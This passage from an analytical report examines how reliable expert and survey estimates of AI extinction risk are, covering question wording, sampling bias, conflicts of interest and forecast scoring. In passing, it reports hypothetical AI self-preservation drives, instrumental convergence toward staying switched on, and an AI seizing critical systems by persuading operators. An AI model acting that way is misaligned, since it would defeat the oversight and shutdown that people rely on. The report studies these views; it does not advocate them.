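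The experiment doesn't show which change caused the fall, because the organisers introduced the examples and the new format together. The format probably had some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally perceive a risk as smaller when they see it as a percentage rather than a frequency, such as 5 in every 100. Someone who wants to convey a given level of worry might therefore write a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. But this effect seems unlikely to account for a factor of 600,000.

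The examples probably mattered more. In follow-up work, the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret this. The respondents may have been badly calibrated, or may just have meant that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the list ended. So the experiment gives little reason to replace 2% with 1 in 30 million, which may be just as much a product of the question.

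Nobody appears to have replicated the effect, and the crucial test would be on experts. Karger said in a September 2024 interview that the Institute had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters. Pavel Atanasov was then leading a larger experiment on low-probability forecasts. About a year later, Grace wrote in her FAQ that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once.

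There are reasons to expect a smaller effect among experts. Someone who has already settled on a probability can convert it from one format to another, while someone who has never thought about the question has to make up an answer. Specialist panels also give very small numbers without being shown rare events, such as lightning strikes, for comparison. The median in the Institute's 2026 survey was 0.08%, so the experts were evidently not limiting themselves to a few whole numbers. But even an effect a thousand times weaker among AI researchers would turn a 5% estimate into less than 0.01%, so it would be rash to assume that expertise makes it negligible.

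### What people mean by 5% and 50%

Grace's best-known reply to the experiment is that rounding is unlikely to explain answers of 5%. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.0001% but feels that the answer should be a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% do stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that this can't affect the median.

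I would grant this for anyone who has a number in mind, but the objection is stronger for people who don't.

Someone asked for a probability may think only that extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about, and then pick a percentage that sounds small. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% fits that description well. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at around 15%.

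Grace's second reply works better against this version. She asks what 10% and 50% stand for if 5% stands for something below 1%. Many respondents gave such answers, and it would be strange if they were all confused attempts to write minuscule numbers. Even if people stretch the scale, those who answer 50% are presumably more worried than those who answer 5%. The answers would then still rank respondents by how worried they are, but we couldn't use the numbers to calculate expected deaths.

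She also points out that people who think a lot about AI risk will have come across other unlikely events. If comparing AI risk with such events reliably lowered estimates, these people should give lower numbers, but respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who find a risk plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it, so their higher estimates may have led to the extra thought.

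Asking about an unlikely event may also change how likely it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people normally treat tiny probabilities as zero but overestimate them once someone asks. If so, no survey can recover a researcher's earlier probability estimate, because the researcher may not have had one before being asked.

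Experts have trouble with probability scales even in their own field. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes specialists in cancer of the oesophagus who had to mark probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt the scale gave them very little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks partly for looks. They also found it nearly impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. AI researchers estimating the probability of human extinction have no past cases to picture.

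An answer of 50% is hard to interpret because "fifty-fifty" can mean "I don't know". In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 269 AI researchers guessed other people's views about whether AI systems will have subjective experience by a given date. Their median guess was exactly 50% both for fellow researchers and for the public. Some of them may have meant 50% literally, but the same answer from someone who didn't know would look identical.

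Respondents who answer 50% because they have no idea affect the mean catastrophe estimate more than the median. If a tenth of the respondents to the general extinction question had done this, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to about 12.4%. The median would move to what is now the 45th percentile, which Grace calculates is still 5% when the three extinction questions are combined.

### How much of the objection survives

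The wording of a question does change experts' answers. It can shift the dates they give by decades. On the risk questions that researchers have tested on AI experts, it changes the estimates by roughly a factor of two. The factor of 600,000 comes from members of the public, and nobody knows how much of that effect would carry over to experts.

The claim that no wording deserves more trust fairly describes current knowledge, but that could change. Karger suggests testing different formats on questions with known answers, such as how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge. Early results from a few hundred people in Atanasov's experiment suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others. A format that produces accurate answers to such questions might still fail for extinction, where there are no statistics to recall, but it would deserve more trust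 than one that fails for both.

The wording of a question affects the answers but doesn't fully determine them. People who received the same general question about extinction gave widely different answers, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Wording also can't explain changes between surveys that used the same wording. The expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and even the 2023 wording that produced the later date gave an earlier one than the combined 2022 forecast.

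The objection does establish that the beliefs are vague and that the published numbers overstate their precision. Grace and colleagues concede that framing effects make even the combined answer to a particular question an unreliable guide to the truth. An assessment can fairly say that many AI researchers, when asked for a percentage, don't treat extinction or permanent disempowerment as a negligible possibility. It can't say as confidently that they believe the probability is 5% rather than 2% or 10%, and it has no evidence about what they would answer in the "1 in X" format.

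### What an assessment could require

An assessment doesn't run its own surveys, but its writers can set conditions for citing them. The most useful condition is that organisers randomly assign respondents to different wordings of a question and publish the result for each. The assessment should then print every result with the exact question, rather than picking one or averaging them. An average such as 2047 hides how much the answers differ between wordings, which readers most need to see.

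The AI Impacts survey meets this condition for the question's content but not for the answer format. A future edition could give some respondents the percentage format and others the "1 in X" format, each with and without examples of unlikely events. Comparing these four groups would separate the effects of the two changes that the tournament's organisers made at once. With more than 2,000 respondents, each group would have over 500 people.

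Small expert panels can't be split this way. Dividing the 30 or so AI experts in the 2022 tournament among four wordings would have left seven or eight people for each. Such a panel could instead answer the same question twice, some weeks apart and in different formats. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used a similar design with 1,147 members of the public, who answered two sets of forecasting questions in the first survey and again in the fifth with the formats reversed. Experts might remember their earlier answers, but if they gave 5% the first time and 1 in a million the second, the organisers could at least ask which they meant.

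The format also affects how readers understand the estimates. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving the same figure in more than one form, such as "5%, or 5 in every 100". For probabilities below 1%, it suggests that frequencies may be easier to follow than decimals, but warns that readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A table of catastrophe estimates should therefore use the same denominator throughout, such as 38 in 10,000 for the superforecasters' extinction estimate and 300 in 10,000 for the AI experts'.

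## Whose estimates should count

Critics of the AI Impacts survey tend to conflate two complaints. One is that the respondents don't represent AI researchers, and the other is that AI researchers aren't experts on catastrophe. Better sampling would address the first complaint but not the second.

An assessment needs to distinguish the complaint that a survey's sample is unrepresentative from the complaint that its respondents lack relevant knowledge, because the two affect different claims. The assessment can say "the median AI researcher said 5%" only if the sample is representative. To say "experts put the chance at 5%", the respondents must also know something about the question.

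### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and one journal. They emailed the 20,066 whose addresses they could find, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. They received 2,778 responses, a fairly ordinary rate of 15%. In an analysis they cite, the median rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations is about 10%.

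A survey with an ordinary response rate can still have serious non-response bias, which arises when those who answer differ in their views from those who don't. The organisers tried to limit it by offering $50, sending at least four reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people seem to have left because of the questions they saw. According to Grace's FAQ, about 15% of those who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

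People could also have decided not to take the survey before opening it. The invitation listed the organisers' affiliations and linked to earlier editions, so anyone who knew the survey could guess what it would ask. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

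The organisers also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. These gaps matter only if the groups disagree about the risk, and mostly they don't. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of invitees. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, against 5% for Europe and North America, so having too few of them would make the overall result too low.

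Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that such a survey attracts junior people, who get less email or are keener to be heard. She appears to have been right, judging by the citation figures. But seniority had little effect on how probable respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, according to the journal version of the paper. Mitchell also objected that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't address this objection, because both groups published at the six chosen venues.

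The most persuasive check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" ("It has come up in conversation a few times"), the median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who can't remember thinking about a danger are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn others about it, so the 5% was not produced by people who took part because they were worried. But this check can't detect whether sceptics who had thought about the subject dismissed it and ignored the invitation.

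### How different the silent majority would have to be

Some arithmetic shows how much the missing 85% could change. Take the question about long-run impact, which every respondent received. About 58% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. If *x* is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *x*

The median stays at 5% or more only if this is at least 50%, which requires *x* to be at least about 49%. So the true median would be below 5% if non-respondents were only nine or ten percentage points less likely than respondents to answer 5% or more. A gap of that size is quite possible, and the checks above couldn't rule it out.

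If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give at least 5%, the share among everyone invited would still be about a third. Non-response could therefore easily change the exact median, but it is unlikely to overturn the finding that a large minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously. That finding would fail only if non-respondents held almost completely different views from colleagues who publish at the same conferences.

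There is some direct evidence that 5% might be a bit high. In a 2019 survey that the journal paper cites, Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 researchers, and 524 (20%) took part. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The two teams recruited at overlapping venues, and it isn't clear why the answers differ. An assessment that cites the 5% should cite the 2% next to it.

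A future survey could reduce the uncertainty by inviting fewer people and paying each of them more. The organisers tested the $50 payment on a pilot group, and it raised the response rate substantially. A reader commenting on Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested paying a random sample of perhaps 4,000 people more, for instance $100 each. If the organisers invited 2,000 people at that rate and half replied, the payments would total $100,000, less than the roughly $139,000 that 2,778 payments of $50 would cost. Those 1,000 replies, at a 50% response rate, would be better evidence of what AI researchers think than 2,778 replies at 15%.

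### A larger survey that seems to disagree

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The results first appeared in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk, while 11% mentioned malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

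O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL have a larger sample than AI Impacts, but not a better one. They give a response rate of 7.6%, whereas Grace puts it at 4%. Both are right, because 7.6% of the people invited started the questionnaire and about 4% were included in the analysis. The corresponding figures for the AI Impacts survey were about 18% and 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues also surveyed a wider population, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who only apply it, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

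More importantly, the 3% is the share of respondents who named existential risk ahead of everything else. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The AI Impacts respondents held both views. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, the highest share for any scenario. The two surveys are therefore compatible.

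In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey "suggests not". She did most of the UCL team's sorting of answers into categories. Her summary goes further than the question allows, because people asked for one worry had no chance to mention a second. The result also depends on which categories are counted. Another 4% of answers were about aligning or controlling AI and 1% were about humans losing their agency, so up to about 8% concerned something close to the outcomes in the AI Impacts question. The exact share is uncertain because one answer could fall into several categories.

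The UCL survey does show that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. In it, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. An assessment that printed only the 5% figure would wrongly suggest that the profession is frightened.

### Experts on what

Even if the sample were perfect, it would still be fair to question whether someone who improves image recognition knows the probability of human extinction. A good estimate requires judging how fast AI will improve, whether developers can keep control of it, how much it would help someone build a weapon, and how governments and armies would react. Publishing at an AI conference is evidence that a person knows about the pace of AI progress and perhaps something about whether developers can keep control.

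Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and say they may lack expertise in the non-technical factors. O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future at all. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that he doesn't think most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis.

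Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole group. This is the best evidence that the sample isn't full of activists and that the 5% reflects ordinary researchers' opinion. But it also makes the figure harder to present as the product of expertise, since those respondents had almost nothing to go on.

The survey can still correct the assumption, common according to Grace's FAQ, that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That assumption is about what researchers think, so their answers can refute it even if they have no expertise on catastrophe.

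### How the number moves with the group

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, four groups answered the same question about the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% for AI experts, and 4.75% for people who study existential risk in general. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest. But the groups were small, with only 15 general existential-risk experts, and the journal paper gives wide confidence intervals of 1% to 4% for the nuclear and biological experts and 1.9% to 14% for the general ones. The three expert groups may therefore not differ from one another. The superforecasters' estimates do seem to be lower than the experts', since their confidence interval is only 0.1% to 0.75%.

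Groups that form around a concern about AI give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's.

Part of the gap exists because the question covered every cause of extinction, not just AI. Some attendees also said that most of their probability was for disempowerment, and one put extinction itself below 10%. That could explain some of the gap with the tournament's 4.75%, but it explains less of the gap with the AI Impacts survey, which also included disempowerment and found 5% for the next 100 years.

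Most of the rest is probably due to selection. People tend to work on existential risk because they already think it is high. This doesn't prove them wrong, since epidemiologists who study pandemics presumably also think pandemics are likelier than the average doctor does. But an epidemiologist who decides that a virus is milder than feared still has a job and a subject to study, whereas someone who decides that AI poses no existential risk has little reason to attend a summit about it. The people who looked into the question and were unconvinced are therefore missing from the summit.

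### Whether the doubters know less

If specialists are more worried because they understand the subject better, their estimates deserve more weight. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether this explains their worry. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked them how familiar they were with certain concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

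The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool. They thought that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those who held the tool view knew less about AI safety research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Across both clusters, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

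Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data fit the reverse explanation equally well, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to read about instrumental convergence. The correlation between knowing that term and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

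Field also ran an experiment that could have distinguished between the explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If ignorance of the arguments causes scepticism, reading them should reduce it. Opinions changed too little to distinguish the effect from chance. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

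*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a large change after a longer exposure at Harvard. The median estimate of 89 people rose from 50% before a talk, conversation and question session to 70% afterwards. The survey had no comparison group, and Nate Soares, one of its two authors, had co-written the book the event was about. The rise could reflect learning or persuasion, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

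Field also found that the safety researchers knew less about machine learning than the other respondents did, especially its harder concepts. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. A group that small is weak evidence, but it is at least plausible that each camp lacks some of what the other knows.

### People who work for AI companies

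Employees of companies that build advanced AI can see models and test results before outsiders do, which gives them knowledge that would be useful in an assessment. But they may also own shares in their employer, and O'Donovan and colleagues argue for scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial or political stake.

An employee's stake in an AI company might distort their published estimate in either direction. Playing down the risk helps the company avoid regulation, while playing it up makes the product sound powerful and may encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Readers can't correct for the bias if they don't know which direction it runs.

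The surveys show only slight differences between researchers in industry and academia. Company researchers in the UCL survey were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but according to Karanam the share who named existential risk as their main worry was the same in industry and academia. In Field's survey, company researchers agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27 on a scale from 1 to 5), though the survey included only about 18 of them. The AI Impacts medians were identical for the two groups. However, "industry" here includes researchers at any firm, so these results don't isolate the staff of the few laboratories that build the most advanced models, who have the most knowledge and the largest stakes.

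Researchers and organisations that work on existential risk also have an interest, because they depend on donors who consider the risk serious. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has backed such work, funded the AI Impacts survey, and some researchers suspect that this influenced the questions. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a funder. A stronger defence is that her team registered its analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so readers can check the results without trusting anyone's motives.

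Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave very few people who know the subject. An assessment should instead require each expert to disclose employers, shareholdings and funders, and should print company employees' estimates separately. It could also rely on those employees mainly to report evidence, such as what a model did in an internal test, and let people without a stake in the company decide what that evidence implies about the risk.

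### Rules for choosing the experts

An assessment could adopt a formal rule for whose estimates it reports. The table shows the results of several possible rules, using medians from Grace and colleagues. Each row compares answers to the same question, but the questions differ between rows. The first four rows are about extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the last three are about extinction by 2100.

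| Rule for inclusion | Median under the rule | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Published at a leading AI venue | 5% (general version) | None |
| Has thought a lot about the subject | 9% | 5% for those who had thought little |
| Took first degree in Asia | 10% | 5% for Europe and for North America |
| Works in academia, not industry | 5% | 5% for industry |
| Expert on nuclear or biological risks | 2% | 3% for AI experts |
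| Expert on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 3% for AI experts |
| Strong record on short-term forecasts | 0.38% | 3% for AI experts |

A publication rule is easy to apply and doesn't depend on anyone's views about risk, so it is the best way to measure what the profession thinks. However, it includes people who have never considered the question. Requiring some prior thought excludes them and nearly doubles the estimate, but it also favours people who were already worried. This bias is most severe when only specialists in existential risk are included. Choosing people by their forecasting record avoids the bias and gives the lowest estimate, though success at short-term questions may not carry over to a catastrophe decades away.

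A UN body would also have to consider where its experts come from. The regional difference in the AI Impacts survey gives reason to doubt that fear of AI catastrophe is confined to the West. But its "Asia" category combines people from countries as different as China, India and Japan, and is based on where they took their first degree, which may not be where they work. In the UCL survey, 17% of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 60% of those were in China or India. That leaves fewer than 300 people for the other 45 such countries in the sample. The questionnaire was available only in English. Neither survey can support a claim about what AI researchers in Africa or Latin America believe.

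A panel balanced across kinds of expert works badly if the assessment publishes a single median, because the choice of one member can decide the result. Suppose a panel has 41 people, and the forecasters all say 0.4% while the existential-risk specialists all say 5%. With 21 forecasters and 20 specialists, the median is 0.4%. Replacing one forecaster with a specialist raises it to 5%, more than twelve times as high, even though nobody has changed their mind.

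An assessment panel can avoid this by setting its selection rules before it sees any estimates, and by reporting each group's estimate separately, with an explanation of how the group was selected. A government that trusts forecasters more than AI researchers could then knowingly choose the forecasters' estimate.

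## Whether a forecast that cannot be checked is scientific evidence

Choosing between superforecasters and AI researchers would be easier if someone could check whose estimates are more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters known, checks forecasts by defining the event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a satisfactory way to check a forecast that all humans will die.

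### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments should not rely on these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they write that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a judgement that the sceptic has reason to trust. They argue that all three fail for human extinction from AI.

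A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. The choice of class always involves some intuition, but a different choice might change the insurer's estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, upheavals like the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

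A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed a globally catastrophic asteroid impact, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory, because the unknowns concern technology and governance rather than a purely physical system.

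The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to make out on the organisers' graph. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a factor of 100 or more. They also read the participants' reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. For example, participants suggested that an AI system might take over critical systems by persuading their operators, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

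The philosopher Carissa Véliz also draws a sceptical conclusion from the spread, writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless" (quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030*, 2026). If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the disagreement doesn't show that both are worthless, and Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

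Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the claim about past cases is a matter of degree. *Forecasting AI overview* describes an attempt to form a reference class for AI catastrophes from data on historical catastrophes and extinctions, on the grounds that most expert forecasters start from such a base rate. These data could help estimate how often anything kills a tenth of humanity. They are much less useful for estimating how far AI would change that rate, which is the most important part of the forecast and still has to come from the forecaster's judgement.

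In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy, though not to making them as an academic activity. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A scientific assessment doesn't recommend restrictions, so this argument applies more to the governments that read it than to the people who write it. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present researchers' aggregate answers, which would count against an assessment that passed those answers on.

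Kapoor was in the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. In the section on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues describe the experts' disagreement in words and call loss of control "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Elsewhere they quote a forecast from a Forecasting Research Institute survey that AI will use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which anyone will be able to check in a few years. This treatment fits Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but more than 100 experts guided the report, so the choice may not have been theirs.

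They still held this view in 2026, when they reposted the essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the preface, they call the newer estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024, but make clear that they favour numerical forecasts in general. Narayanan advises LEAP, the expert panel that gave some of the catastrophe estimates discussed earlier, and considers it extremely valuable.

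Kapoor and Narayanan object to the probability estimates even though they consider AI important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani describe advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Someone could share all their views about the technology and still think they are wrong about the estimates, or the reverse.

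### How scoring works and why it fails here

The most common way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score. For a single forecast it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

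Under this formula, forecasters can expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If they say 90% instead, they can expect 0.25, which is worse. The score also improves when a forecaster can tell rainy days from dry ones, so it measures more than calibration. A forecaster who gave the long-run average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated but not very useful.

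Suppose two experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and 0.5%, and the deadline passes without one. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0025 and 0.000025, and a forecast of 0% would have received a perfect score of 0. The second expert did better than the first, but this would have happened 95% of the time even if the true risk were 5%.

The weakness of this evidence can be calculated. If the chance is 0.5%, the probability of no catastrophe is 0.995, and if the chance is 5%, it is 0.95. A single non-event therefore favours the lower estimate by 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.047 to 1. With *n* independent and comparable non-events, these ratios multiply, and the evidence favours the lower estimate by 20 to 1 when

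(0.995 ÷ 0.95)<sup>*n*</sup> = 20

*n* = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.995 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 65

So it would take about 65 non-events. If each estimate covers 100 years, that means 6,500 years without a catastrophe, with the danger staying the same throughout. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.005 to 1. Even 65 non-events wouldn't settle the matter for someone who had started out strongly convinced of the higher estimate.

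A catastrophe would be far more informative because it would immediately favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but nobody could use that evidence if the catastrophe were human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters could not prove themselves on other rare events instead, because a habit of overestimating such events is undetectable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Being 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score would take on the order of a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more severely, would still require about a hundred million.

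These numbers are so large because the imaginary forecasters answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between the sets outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either scoring rule. If all the questions concerned events with true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A test that large is possible, since statistics exist for many rare accidents and diseases. It could identify forecasters who can't tell 1% from one in a million, but passing it would not show that a forecaster knows the probability of an AI catastrophe.

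The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers have tested it on shorter-term questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it worked about as well as ordinary scoring. It works if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and seeking the truth is their best way to predict what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for AI catastrophe, because forecasters can find little evidence however hard they try, and future participants could copy the medians the tournament has published.

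### What the short-term record shows

The tournament's participants also answered many questions with early deadlines. When the organisers checked the first results in 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two main groups assigned to four AI achievements.

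| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%, which yields a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts gave it 8.6%, which yields about 0.84. But the four results are not independent, because faster progress than either group expected could explain all of them.

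The participants didn't underestimate technological progress in general. The median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 were $3.50 per kilogram from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

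The correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. This is the most important result for an assessment, because if the most accurate participants had consistently given low estimates of catastrophe, or consistently high ones, there would have been a reason to favour that end of the range. The evidence so far provides no reason to favour either end.

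This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 suggestion that anyone who gives weight to the catastrophe estimates should prefer those of forecasting specialists to those of AI experts. They based it on earlier research that had found domain experts to be worse forecasters. In the tournament, the domain experts did about as well as the superforecasters overall and better on AI. The superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophe may still be right, but their results on these questions give no extra reason to trust them.

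Forecasting skill may still matter despite the zero correlation over three years. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone who predicts hydrogen prices well can still be bad at predicting language models. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively about superintelligence, has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

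### Mathematics arrived early

The AI Impacts survey offers another check. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and a 50% chance that it would be able to solve long-standing open problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by around 2050.

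In November 2026, about three years after the survey, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The proof also meets any ordinary standard for publication in a top journal, though respondents might have had more than one result in mind for the first milestone. A 50% date leaves room for early arrival, so one surprise can't prove that the forecast was badly calibrated. But the miss is very large, and it is in the same direction as the tournament's misses on AI.

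The forecasts underestimated the speed of mathematical progress, but an assessment should not infer from this that the 5% for extinction or disempowerment was too low. Researchers might misjudge how soon AI can prove a theorem and still judge correctly how well people will control it. The general question about extinction also had no deadline, so an error of 20 years in the arrival of advanced AI might make little difference to the answer.

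The error may matter, because the LEAP experts gave a catastrophe by 2100 five times the probability under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. If other experts reason the same way, those who underestimated the pace of AI also gave lower estimates of catastrophe than they would have given with better information. Their old estimates would then be inconsistent with what they now know, but this would not show that their new estimates were accurate.

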